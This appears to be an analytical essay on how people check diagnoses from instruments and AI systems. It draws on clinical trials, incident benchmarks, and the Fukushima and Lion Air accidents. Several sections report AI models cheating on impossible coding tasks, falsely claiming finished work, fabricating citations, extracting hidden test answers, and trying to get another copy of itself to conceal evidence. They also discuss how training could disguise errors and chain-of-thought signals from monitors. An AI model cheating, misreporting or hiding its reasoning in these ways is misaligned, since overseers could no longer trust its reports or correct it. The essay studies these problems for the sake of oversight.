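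The physicians who received flawed recommendations scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent in the other group, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after adjustment. Their preferred diagnosis was correct in 76.1 percent of cases, compared with 90.5 percent in the other group. Since the recommendations were wrong in only half of their cases, the wrong advice must have lowered diagnostic accuracy by about 29 points in those cases, if accuracy in the others was unharmed.

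The control group in this trial received error-free AI advice, so the result doesn't show whether the physicians would have done better with no AI. A simulated study of 223 health professionals did make that comparison. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that the professionals were significantly less accurate with wrong AI advice than with no AI.

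A warning can limit the damage. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians took a similar test with ChatGPT-5.1, whose recommendations again contained errors in three of the six cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks and, with each recommendation, a traffic light and an accuracy rating averaged from three language models of different families. That group scored 7.6 points higher (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Because it saw both cues, the trial can't show which one helped. The traffic light works a little like the AOA DISAGREE message that was missing on Lion Air 610, and it would fail if the other models made the same error as ChatGPT.

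Some results are much less alarming. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which pathologists reviewed samples with and without an AI model. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. In only 12 of those, a tenth, did a pathologist become less accurate by adopting the model's error, and the total harm was small because the model made so few errors. The physicians in the planted-error trials received bad advice in half of their cases, far more than a hospital would tolerate from a real product, so their overall losses in accuracy shouldn't be read as forecasts.

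Following wrong advice also does little to reduce accuracy when a person would have been wrong anyway. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) studied 122 questions that researchers had passed to people because confidence in the answers was low. With one form of AI assistance, participants adopted the AI's suggestion 77 percent of the time when it was right and 61 percent when it was wrong. Those who rejected a wrong suggestion were correct only 29 percent of the time, so there was little accuracy to lose. The assistance did not significantly change accuracy on the questions where the AI was wrong.

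There is less evidence on engineers, and it is less direct. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), a paper on AI code review, describes a controlled study in which expert developers received reviews written by a language model. The reviews redirected the developers' attention, and they found more minor problems but no additional serious ones, and saved no time. In an industrial study of 4,335 proposed code changes, developers acted on many automated comments but also reported faulty and irrelevant ones, so they did not accept everything. These studies suggest a risk that engineers will miss a problem the AI left out, because dealing with the problems it listed leaves them less time to look for others.

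### When reasons help and when they don't

If reasons mainly misled people, advice with reasons should do more harm than a bare answer. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, found otherwise. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each, with scans, and randomly assigned them to work alone or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4:

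- A single diagnosis with little or no explanation raised accuracy by 5.0 percentage points over working alone, which was not statistically significant.
- A ranked list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification, raised it by 2.5 points, also not significant.
- Step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis raised it by 12.2 points, which was significant.

Step-by-step reasoning didn't make the radiologists more likely to follow an error either. When GPT-4 gave both a wrong diagnosis and a wrong explanation, 30.4 percent of answers matched its diagnosis if the radiologists saw step-by-step reasoning, and 30.6 percent if they saw only the diagnosis. With the ranked list, 80.0 percent matched the first entry. This should worry designers of diagnostic systems, because a list of alternatives looks cautious. Riddell and colleagues' models had to answer in much the same format, with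 three ranked hypotheses.

These figures call for caution. GPT-4's first answer was wrong in only seven of the 20 cases with the list and four with step-by-step reasoning, so a few unusual cases could shift the percentages a lot. The step-by-step advice was also correct slightly more often than the bare diagnosis (80 percent against 75). When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where the advice was right in every format or wrong in every format, step-by-step reasoning no longer had a significant effect.

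Citations, another kind of reason, produced a more troubling pattern. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built CORA, a system that answers dermatology questions and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 questions alone, then saw CORA's answer and its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own answer.

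Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. After seeing CORA's answer, physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Whether they took good advice or resisted bad advice was closely related to what they thought of the citations:

| Situation | No citation seemed to support CORA | At least one citation seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right | 34.0% switched to the right answer (17 of 50) | 76.9% switched to the right answer (93 of 121) |
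| Physician right, CORA wrong | 92.0% kept the right answer (23 of 25) | 34.8% kept the right answer (8 of 23) |

A supporting citation was normally a good sign, like the pressurizer level at Three Mile Island, so it was reasonable for the physicians to rely on it. On questions that three physicians had rated, CORA was right 92.9 percent of the time when most of them found a supporting citation, and 65.8 percent when they didn't.

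The study can't prove that the citations caused physicians to give up correct answers. Chanda and colleagues did not assign supporting citations at random, and questions for which a textbook seems to support the wrong answer may be harder. The figures for resisting bad advice also come from only 48 decisions.

A popular remedy for overreliance on AI is to have people decide before they see its recommendation. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper about AI systems that audit software for security flaws, cites research showing that this makes people rely on the AI less. Every physician in the CORA study recorded an answer first, but in 15 of 23 cases they still replaced a right answer with a wrong one that seemed to have a source.

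*Trusting the Tool* also cites evidence that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's output is easy compared with solving the problem alone. This may help explain why the radiology and dermatology results differ. A radiologist can compare each step of the reasoning with the scan. A dermatologist can check that a cited passage agrees with the answer, but the answer may still not fit the patient. An engineer in the middle of an outage is probably closer to the dermatologist, because a written explanation takes a minute to read but a chain of causes may take hours to verify. The comparison with engineers is an inference, as neither study involved them.

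Checking the evidence an AI cites may do little to expose a wrong diagnosis. A software example comes from *Causely* (2026), a vendor's benchmark of its own diagnostic product, so the choice of example is not neutral. Testers asked Codex, an AI coding agent, for the root cause of an incident that had not happened. Codex found refused connections in the logs of a checkout service and traced them to the restart of another component 74 minutes earlier. An engineer who checked this evidence would have found it, because both past events had left traces, but Codex had wrongly combined them into a current incident.

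### Wrong causes that read like right ones

Automatic scoring can fail in a similar way. For *CloudIR-Bench*, Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026) collected 950 incident reports published by the operators of Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, GitHub and Atlassian. They removed sentences that revealed the cause, then asked eight language models to name the cause from the title and a short summary. They scored each answer with four standard formulas that measure how closely its words or meaning resemble the engineers' account.

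The researchers also judged by hand a sample of 375 proposed root causes, which three models gave for 25 incidents from each operator. They rated 99 correct, or 26.4 percent, and only seven as precise matches. GPT-4.1 got 34 of its 125 right, yet its average score for similarity of meaning was between about 80 and 82 out of 100 for every operator. That score was not meant as a percentage of correct answers, and anyone who read it that way would badly overestimate the model.

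In July 2022, Google's customers couldn't attach files to support cases for five and a half hours because of a configuration change in a load balancer, which distributes traffic among servers. The model's diagnosis was a problem with the file upload function, "likely due to an issue with the backend service, API, or database". This diagnosis scored well even though it was wrong and too vague to act on.

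Tran and colleagues explain why a wrong diagnosis can still score well. Descriptions of root causes often have the form "A due to B", where A is the symptom and B is the cause. The incident summary usually contains A, so a model can repeat A accurately and guess B. The scoring formulas then give credit for A and for stock phrases that most incident reports share.

These were formulas, not human reviewers, so the result doesn't show how many wrong causes an engineer would accept. But a person could make the same mistake, because someone who knows that file uploads failed will recognise half of the model's sentence as true. Zewe's explanation of the hot drain pipe at Three Mile Island also combined a true symptom with a wrong cause.

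The models also rarely left the cause open for lack of evidence. The annotators recorded this in only 16 of the 375 answers, even though a title and a short summary must often have been too little to identify the cause. The three models in the sample are much less capable than the best systems of late 2026, which may do better on both counts.

### What training leaves behind

Training a model on similarity scores like these would reward it for repeating the symptom in the style of an incident report. Human graders create a milder version of the same problem. Training makes a model more likely to produce whatever graders approve, and they approve an error they miss as much as a correct answer. This can happen without any intent to deceive, so the errors can still be non-adversarial.

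Suppose a model makes 100 errors, of which 90 are easy to notice and 10 are hard. Reviewers catch 90 percent of the easy errors and 10 percent of the hard ones. These numbers are invented, but they show what training could do:

| | Easy errors | Hard errors | Caught | Survive review | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90 | 10 | 82 | 18 | 82% |
| Training removes nine tenths of the easy errors | 9 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 | 48% |
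| Training turns half of the easy errors into hard ones | 45 | 55 | 46 | 54 | 46% |
| Training turns all of the easy errors into hard ones | 0 | 100 | 10 | 90 | 10% |

A falling catch rate is weak evidence that a system has become more dangerous. If reviewers initially catch 82 of 100 errors, 18 get through. If training then removes nine tenths of the easy errors, the catch rate falls to 48 percent, but the system is safer because only 9.9 errors get through. If training instead disguises half of the easy errors, the catch rate falls to almost the same level, 46 percent, but 54 errors get through.

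In practice, reviewers don't know the catch rate, because they can count only the errors they catch. That count falls from 82 to about 9 if training removes nine tenths of the easy errors, and to 10 if training disguises all the easy errors instead. Both kinds of training would look equally successful, although nine times as many errors go undetected in the second case.

The number of surviving errors is:

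survivors = 18 − 0.1 × (easy errors removed) + 0.8 × (easy errors disguised)

An easy error had a 10 percent chance of surviving review, so removing one prevents 0.1 surviving errors on average. Disguising one raises that chance to 90 percent, which adds 0.8 surviving errors on average. One disguised error therefore cancels the benefit of removing eight easy ones. The exact ratio depends on the invented catch rates, but disguising an error will always add more surviving errors than removing one prevents if reviewers are good at catching easy errors and bad at catching hard ones.

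Repairing an instrument can also replace an obvious fault with one that nobody notices. This happened on the Lion Air aircraft when the engineer in Denpasar replaced a faulty sensor with a miscalibrated one. That was bad luck, because the miscalibration had nothing to do with the original fault. In AI training, however, the errors that the grader misses directly affect what the model learns.

### Evidence for removal and for disguise

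The closest evidence on whether real training removes errors or disguises them comes from coding tasks, where models sometimes cheat or misreport their work. This evidence is indirect, because cheating is different from making a mistake in a diagnosis.

A task with no honest solution makes a good test of removal. Any apparent success must involve some kind of cheating, so the tester doesn't have to spot the trick. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the system card that Anthropic published for its model Claude Mythos Preview (a system card is a developer's report on tests of a model), gives these rates of cheating on impossible tasks:

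| Impossible task | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, no instruction about cheating | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding, told not to cheat | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Using a computer's graphical interface, neutral instructions | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Using a computer's graphical interface, told not to cheat | 31.6% | 3.8% |

The newer model cheated less in every condition, which suggests that the cheating can be removed, but it still cheated on a fifth of the coding tasks after being told not to. The summary also mentions fabricated input data and citations of sources the model had not consulted, either of which would be serious in a diagnosis.

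False claims about finished work are closer to diagnostic errors, because they misreport evidence. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), an engineering guide to a later Anthropic system card, gives a rate of 4.6 percent for dishonest summaries of coding work, against 65.2 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A drop that large is encouraging, but how encouraging depends on how the testers checked the summaries. Better disguise could explain some of the drop if they looked for familiar signs of dishonesty in the text, but not if they compared each summary with what the model had done.

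Other measurements depend heavily on catching cheating. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half of the time. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code detailing the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests.

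| How METR scored detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, the standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given; beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

METR considers none of these figures robust. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, and the difference comes entirely from how the scorers treated the cheating they caught. Any cheating they missed would have counted as success under all three methods. A model that cheated just as often but less visibly would therefore get a higher estimate. The measurement would also look more reliable, because the three methods would score fewer attempts differently.

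GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was fairly easy to see, so this case isn't evidence that training had disguised it. METR was somewhat reassured because it thought OpenAI would probably also detect more worrying tendencies. But METR says it could become more concerned if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to evade detection. Some of the incidents also went beyond honest error, including attempts by the model to have another copy of itself conceal evidence. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, and METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

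Training does seem to remove some errors. The drops in errors on impossible tasks are hard to explain otherwise, unless the models recognised the tests and behaved differently in them. The evidence that training disguises errors is weaker, but the worked example shows why even a small amount of disguise would matter.

### A deployed model does not learn from being caught

In an ordinary deployment, an AI model's false diagnoses don't become harder to detect just because an engineer has caught one. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and these stay fixed until the developer retrains or replaces the model.

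The context, meaning the instructions, documents and conversation that the model receives, can change immediately and make a large difference. An instruction not to cheat nearly halved Claude Mythos Preview's cheating on impossible coding tasks, with no change to its weights. For Claude Opus 4.6 on the graphical-interface tasks, the same kind of instruction was associated with more cheating.

An engineer's doubts also become part of the context, so a model can use them to generate a new defence of a wrong answer. A colleague who starts a new conversation won't see that defence unless the system saves notes between conversations.

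Adding examples can also change how convincing an answer looks. Tran and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 five similar past incidents along with each new one, and its proposed causes became slightly closer in meaning to the engineers' accounts. On Azure, for instance, the similarity score rose from 81.7 to 82.4. But these scores come from the same formulas that give wrong answers high marks when they sound right, so the improvement might reflect better diagnosis or just better imitation of an incident report.

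An organisation can also favour hidden errors without retraining the model. A team might rewrite its instructions to the model after every complaint, or choose the product that attracts the fewest complaints. Either way, the errors that its engineers don't complain about remain. This is an inference from the selection argument, and the effect would develop over successive software updates and purchasing decisions, not during an emergency.

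### Keeping one signal out of training

Developers can protect a channel they use to check a model by not training on it. The main example is the chain of thought, the text that many models write while working towards an answer. If graders penalise bad reasoning there, training may remove it, or may only teach the model to stop writing it down. METR credits OpenAI with not training against the chain of thought, which reduces the pressure on a model to conceal its intentions.

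A signal like this could help show whether training has removed errors or disguised them. If reading the chain of thought reveals half of all errors, whether they are easy or hard for ordinary reviewers to notice, it would reveal 50 of the 100 errors in the earlier example before training. If training removes nine tenths of the easy errors, 19 errors remain and reading the chain of thought reveals 9.5. If training instead disguises all of the easy errors, reading the chain of thought still reveals 50. Ordinary reviewers would catch 9.1 errors in the first case and 10 in the second, and would have no way to tell the two cases apart.

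This only works while training doesn't shape the model's reasoning, which is difficult to guarantee. The same weights produce both the reasoning and the answer, so training on answers may change the reasoning too. Developers will also be tempted to discard versions of a model whose reasoning looks bad. If they do this repeatedly, they are selecting for reasoning that looks good, even if no grader scores it.

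The chain of thought also helps reviewers catch some honest errors more than others. It might show that the system never fetched an important reading, or fetched it and then misreported it. But if the system misinterpreted the evidence, as Zewe did, its reasoning would contain the same plausible explanation as its answer. To catch that error, a reviewer would need evidence from outside the model.

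## What a diagnosis can be checked against

Evidence from outside an AI system can settle a diagnosis only if three questions have favourable answers:

- Is there a fact that makes the diagnosis true or false?
- Can someone measure that fact without relying on the system under suspicion?
- Can they measure it before they have to act?

People who claim that instruments are easier to check than AI tend to confuse whether a reading can be checked with how soon it can be checked. A water level is a physical fact that someone can in principle go and check, but at Fukushima doing so took about two months.

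Whether there is a fact to check against is less clear for a diagnosis than for an instrument reading. The claim that a sensor on Lion Air 610 read 21 degrees too high is either true or false. But whether the sensor caused the crash depends partly on what counts as a cause, because the crash also required MCAS, a flight-control function that relied on a single sensor. The narrower claim that MCAS would have stayed inactive with a correct reading is easier to handle because it is either true or false, even though nobody can repeat the flight to find out.

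### The water level at Fukushima Daiichi

An earthquake shut down Unit 1 of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan at 2:46 p.m. on 11 March 2011. The tsunami that followed had cut off the unit's electrical power by 3:37 p.m.

The official inquiry's report, the Investigation Committee's *The Damage and Accident Responses at the Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS*, explains how the reactor's water-level gauge worked. One pipe led to a pressure sensor from low in the reactor vessel. Another led to the same sensor from the reference leg, a column of water outside the vessel that should have stayed at a constant height. The sensor subtracted the pressure in the reference pipe from the pressure in the vessel pipe. As the vessel emptied, the difference became more negative, and the electronics converted it into a height:

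height above the top of the fuel (mm) = 103.3 × (pressure difference + 78.53) − 3,000

The pressure difference is in kilopascals (kPa). The formula follows from the two ends of the gauge's range, which were −78.53 kPa at the bottom of the fuel and −1.06 kPa five metres above the top of the fuel.

The conversion works only while the reference pipe is full. Suppose the pressure is 60 kPa in the vessel pipe and 90 kPa in the full reference pipe. The difference is −30 kPa, and the gauge shows 2.0 metres of water above the fuel. If some of the reference water boils away and its pressure falls to 80 kPa, the difference is only −20 kPa and the gauge shows 3.0 metres, even though the water level in the vessel hasn't changed.

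This probably happened at Unit 1 as heat and steam from the failing reactor reached the pipes. The committee thought the pressure sensor itself was unlikely to be faulty. As with the pressurizer gauge at Three Mile Island, the device measured correctly, but an assumption used to interpret the reading no longer held.

Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran the plant, later reconstructed the accident from computer models and the surviving data. According to TEPCO's *Estimation of accident progression based on the data measured for Unit-1*, the water fell to the top of the fuel at about 6:10 p.m. and to the bottom by about 7:40 p.m. The gauge showed something very different:

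| Time | Gauge A, relative to the top of the fuel | TEPCO's later estimate of the reactor's state |
|---|---|---|
| 9:19 p.m., 11 March | 0.2 m above | Water already below the bottom of the fuel |
| 10:20 p.m. | 0.6 m above | Still no water going in |
| 12:30 a.m., 12 March | 1.3 m above | Some molten fuel already at the bottom of the vessel |
| 6:47 a.m. | 1.2 m above | Bottom of the vessel already failed, with molten fuel falling into the containment |
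| 12:35 p.m. | 1.7 m below | Water in the gauge's pipes boiled away |

The water-level reading rose by more than a metre during the night although nobody was putting water into the reactor. A residual test, like the one for the pump and tank, could have exposed the error. The pressure in the containment vessel was another clue, because by 11:50 p.m. it had reached a value that TEPCO could explain only by a leak from the reactor. But neither clue gave the true water level.

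Around midday on 12 March the reading stopped changing. The Investigation Committee thinks the water in both pipes had boiled away as far as the containment wall, beyond which the pipes were cool. The remaining water would then have produced a constant pressure difference, which the committee calculated as −67.42 kPa. The formula converts this to a water level 1.85 metres below the top of the fuel, close to what the gauge showed.

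Unit 1 had a second gauge of the same type, and by 4:45 p.m. it agreed with the first. The raw data in TEPCO's *Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station Unit 1 Parameters of Water level* (2011) show both readings staying between 1.6 and 1.8 metres below the top of the fuel for the next two weeks, although workers were injecting water for most of that time. The agreement was weak evidence that the readings were right, because the same heat had emptied the pipes of both gauges.

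Workers entered the reactor building and calibrated the gauge in May. TEPCO's *Reactor Core Status of Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station Unit 1* (15 May 2011) reported that the water was lower than the gauge had indicated. According to a provisional analysis, most of the core had fallen to the bottom of the vessel within 16 hours of the shutdown. The work inside the building also showed that the containment was leaking, so TEPCO prioritized circulating cooling water over flooding the containment to the top of the fuel.

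The May analysis still assumed that damage to the vessel was limited. In a later reconstruction, TEPCO estimated that the bottom of the vessel failed at around 6 a.m. on 12 March, though it noted that other analyses gave times from 1 a.m. to noon.

In 2015, muon measurements provided a check of the core that didn't depend on the gauge. Muons are particles from cosmic rays that pass through a building but are less likely to get through dense material such as fuel. TEPCO's *Reactor imaging technology for fuel debris detection by cosmic ray muon* (2015) reported that 26 days of measurement showed no lump of fuel larger than a metre where the core used to be. The method couldn't show where all the fuel had gone.

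The water level had a true value throughout, but people learned it far too late to prevent the meltdown. The false readings still helped investigators because the readings followed a known law. TEPCO could work backwards from them to the water in the pipes, and from there to when the containment got hot. An AI system's invented cause would probably help investigators much less, since it may reflect the model's training or instructions more than the state of the machine.

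### Faults that engineers can reproduce

AI diagnoses vary widely on the same three questions. Some are much easier to check than the water level at Fukushima was, and others are harder.

| Judgement | Is there a fact? | Can people measure it without the suspect system? | In time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water level in Unit 1 | Yes | Yes, with access to the building | No, about two months late |
| Cause of a reproducible software fault | Usually | Yes, by experiment | Often |
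| Cause of a driverless truck's failure | Usually, but experts may disagree about the explanation | Partly, from a recording and the eventual fix | Rarely during the incident |
| Safety of a future AI model | Yes, about how it would behave | Only through indirect tests before release | Not directly |

Suppose an AI system blames failed file uploads on a configuration change, which was the actual cause in the Google incident of July 2022. Engineers can test this diagnosis without relying on the system's account of what happened. They can make the same change on a test copy of the service and see whether uploads fail. They can also revert the change on the live service and see whether uploads recover, which may be a sensible emergency measure anyway.

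Recovery after a revert doesn't prove that the change caused the failure, because reverting often restarts the software, and the restart alone may clear the fault. The evidence is stronger if engineers reapply the change on a test copy and the failure returns.

Intermittent faults take more runs to check. If a fault appears in 5 percent of runs and the revert did nothing, there is still a 60 percent chance (0.95¹⁰) of ten clean runs in a row. It takes 59 clean runs to bring that chance below 5 percent. Some faults also depend on heavy traffic or on the exact timing of messages between services, and a test copy may never reproduce them.

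### One recording of one run

Failures are harder to repeat when the software drives a truck. In *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses*, Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues (2026) studied failures of the driverless haulage trucks that Volvo Autonomous Solutions operates. A truck incident leaves a single recording of a physical run, often several gigabytes in size, and a brief ticket whose timestamp may be off by minutes. With a cloud service, by contrast, engineers can query the running system and compare an outage with thousands of earlier ones. Some tools for self-driving vehicles find causes by rerunning a scenario in simulation under different conditions, but they need a scenario that the simulator can replay.

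Repeating a physical test doesn't guarantee the same result. In one incident, a truck stopped at the edge of a ramp representing a drop it had to avoid, but in some repeat runs it drove onto the edge. The person who filed the ticket had noticed the truck briefly exceeding its speed limit and blamed the speed control. The fault was actually in the software's search for undrivable ground, which ran only below a certain speed. When the truck went slightly too fast, the search switched off and the truck no longer detected the edge.

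In another incident, the misleading instrument was entirely software. During a rollover test, a safety check stopped a truck that was tilting with its dump body raised. After a remote restart, the software reported a safe angle until a timer ran out, and the truck finished unloading before then, still at the same tilt.

Seegers and colleagues built a system in which several AI agents analyse each recording by different methods. They compared it with a single agent using the same model, Claude Sonnet 5, on 12 incidents that engineers had already fixed. Both received the code from just before the fix.

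The multi-agent system and the single agent each produced three hypotheses per incident. In 10 of the 12 incidents, the multi-agent system named a file that the fix had changed, and the single agent did so in 8. A program could score these answers because the fix is on record. The median cost per incident was $8.69 for the multi-agent system and $0.94 for the single agent.

People had more trouble judging the explanations. Two engineers who worked on the driving software compared each of the multi-agent system's hypotheses with the known fix. The first engineer accepted at least one of the three hypotheses in 9 cases, and the second in only 4. The second accepted nothing that the first rejected, so they seem to have differed mainly over how complete an explanation had to be.

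In three cases the system found a correct file or module, but neither engineer accepted its explanation of what went wrong. In another, the fix changed 17 files and the system named none of them, yet both engineers thought it had identified the defect. Twelve incidents are too few for general conclusions, as Seegers and colleagues acknowledge, but they show that a known fix may not be enough to judge whether a diagnosis is right. The fix records what engineers changed, while a diagnosis is also meant to explain how the fault produced the symptom.

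The system's timelines of events did better. Two engineers and two language models each rated the usefulness of all 12 timelines, and none of them gave any timeline the lowest rating, which was for timelines that would have misled the reader. This may be because a timeline contains less interpretation than a theory of the cause. An engineer who doubts an entry can also check it against the recording.

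### The safety of a model nobody has released

A developer who wants to know whether a future AI model is safe has no past incident to reproduce. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that using AI to research this question could produce convincing but catastrophically wrong answers.

One plan would automate research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. AI agents of one generation would study the next and gradually take over more of the research from people. The research would produce an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next model is not scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). If the estimate looked good enough, developers would deploy the new model, and it would join the research on its successor.

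Bowkis and colleagues assume that the agents doing the research are not scheming, so their argument is mostly about non-adversarial error. Their definition still allows isolated misbehaviour, such as cheating on a test.

Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have clear criteria for success, and fuzzy tasks don't. People can still judge some fuzzy tasks reliably, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus. The dangerous tasks are the fuzzy ones on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Bowkis and colleagues call these tasks hard to supervise.

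Judging a future model's safety from an experiment is one of these tasks. Developers have to use proxies, such as honesty tests, experiments on weaker models, or probes of a model's internal workings, because they can't put a powerful model somewhere it could do serious harm and wait to see whether it does. Someone then has to decide how far those results apply to the future model, and combine many results whose errors may be related.

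Science often survives bad judgement because later experiments correct it. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, but gave up the idea after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Alignment research has no comparably safe way to learn from its mistakes. If an assessment is too optimistic, developers may deploy a dangerous model before anyone discovers the error.

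Human researchers make such errors as well. Bowkis and colleagues expect those of AI agents to be harder to find, for several reasons besides the training pressure that favours errors reviewers miss:

- Agents may make mistakes that no person would think to look for. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", for example, and so tell the model under test what the test is for.
- They can produce far more research than people have time to review carefully.
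- They may eventually rely on arguments that people can't follow.
- If they design the measures of safety themselves, a flaw in one measure can spread to all the research that uses it.

More human feedback won't solve this, because reviewers would be approving errors they can't see. Developers could train agents on easier tasks and hope the skill carries over, but they couldn't tell whether it had without a way to judge the hard task. They could also split a hard judgement into smaller questions. That helps if each question is easier than the original, but some will still be fuzzy, and someone has to combine the answers.

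The paper is an argument about what could go wrong and doesn't report an actual case of a false safety assessment. For current models, Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 percent of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished a task in 29 percent of samples. These figures show that AI agents can misreport their work, but the testers caught these cases. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many errors are currently fairly easy to catch, and their warning depends on this changing as the research gets harder to judge.

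The water-level gauge at Fukushima is a parallel case, though this comparison is an inference and not part of the paper. The gauge's pressure sensor could be accurate while the water level was wrong, because the conversion from pressure to level assumed a full reference leg. Similarly, a safety test can record a model's answers accurately while the conclusion about the model is wrong. The reference leg failed because the reactor overheated, which was when operators most needed to know the water level. A proxy that works on today's models might also fail when a model becomes capable enough to be dangerous.

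A probability is hard to check even after the event. Suppose one assessor gives a model a 2 percent chance of scheming and another gives it 20 percent, and developers later establish that it was not scheming. The first assessor gave this outcome a probability of 0.98 and the second gave it 0.80, so the result favours the first by a factor of only 1.2. Ten such results would favour the first assessor by a factor of about 7.6, if both gave the same figures each time. But each result would concern a different model, and a good record with weaker models might not carry over to stronger ones.

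### Tests that no crew can run in flight

In other respects, an AI system is much easier to investigate than an aircraft in trouble. An engineer who doubts the system's diagnosis can save everything it received and rerun the system on it as many times as the budget allows, whereas the captain of Lion Air 610 couldn't return to liftoff and try again with a different sensor.

Rerunning the system on the same inputs shows how stable its diagnosis is. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same inputs can lead to different answers. If 100 reruns produce 30 different causes, the engineer has good reason not to trust the first one. If they all produce the same cause, the diagnosis is stable but may still be wrong.

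An engineer can learn more by changing one input at a time. In the imagined case at Three Mile Island, the engineer could remove the drain-pipe temperature from the evidence and see whether the diagnosis changed. If it didn't, that reading probably had little influence, even if the written explanation cited it. Riddell and colleagues ran this kind of test on a larger scale when they withheld the traces and found that accuracy often improved. A flight crew can't find out how it would have interpreted the same emergency without one of the alarms, because nobody can erase the crew's memory and start over.

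Reruns test the AI system, not the machine it diagnoses. Engineers can create cases with known answers by deliberately breaking a copy of the service. They then ask the AI system what is wrong and compare its answer with the fault they introduced. Riddell and colleagues' 300 test cases came from deliberate faults. A good test should also include healthy systems, since Codex reported a root cause for an incident that had never happened.

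Planted faults answer all three questions well. The testers know the cause because they created it, they don't need the AI system to tell them, and they know before anyone relies on the system. They can also estimate an error rate. If a system diagnoses n independent planted faults without a mistake, the upper limit on its error rate, at 95 percent confidence, is approximately:

error rate < 3 / n

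A perfect score on 300 faults would therefore put the error rate below about 1 percent. Showing that it is below one in ten million, the sort of limit navigation engineers use, would take about 30 million faults diagnosed without a mistake, which would be a huge undertaking even for software.

The estimate applies only to faults like the planted ones. Aviation simulators, in which engineers can safely plant faults, have the same limitation. Boeing's simulator tests of MCAS left out the false sensor reading. AI systems are much easier to test because they can be copied and rerun, but someone still has to think of the right fault to plant.

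Researchers can also see some of what happens inside a model by reading its chain of thought, if it writes one, and measuring the numbers that pass between its parts while it works. Nobody can examine a pilot's reasoning this way during an emergency. But these measurements need interpretation, and Bowkis and colleagues count them among the proxies.

Planted errors could make even safety research easier to check. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team use an AI agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers while another team, with AI help, tries to find them. They also suggest giving agents research problems that people solved after the agents' training data ended, so that only the testers know the answers. Such tests could measure how often a review process misses an error, but they couldn't directly confirm that a new model is safe, because there is no known answer to check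 against.

### Automated researchers with fixed targets

The strongest evidence that AI can do useful safety research comes from problems that researchers already know how to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten such problems, including deception, hallucination, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief). Two of the three researchers are affiliated with Anthropic, whose model Claude Opus 4.8 powered the agents.

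For each problem, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, and spent about 30 minutes using it to train a small open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. It then submitted the trained model to a separate program for scoring and tried to improve on the result. The agents could see each other's methods and scores.

Chen and colleagues fixed the targets in advance. Each problem had three to five benchmarks, and the score on each was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

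share achieved = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that went from 0.4 to 0.7 would have achieved half of the possible improvement. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares across the benchmarks, so it was zero if any benchmark failed to improve. An agent couldn't win by improving one benchmark and ignoring the rest. The program also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

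The agents knew the names of the benchmarks but never saw the test questions. One further benchmark for each problem stayed hidden from them entirely. Chen and colleagues also tested the chosen methods with Petri, an auditing tool that puts a model through simulated adversarial conversations.

The agents' top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten problems. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they improved behaviour in almost all of the Petri tests. They did not solve the problems completely. In two sycophancy runs, for example, the agents achieved 23 and 29 percent of the possible improvement.

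Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 human researchers, who averaged two and a half years' experience in AI safety and had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The researchers proposed methods for seven of the problems, and the agents' best method scored higher on all seven. On average, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

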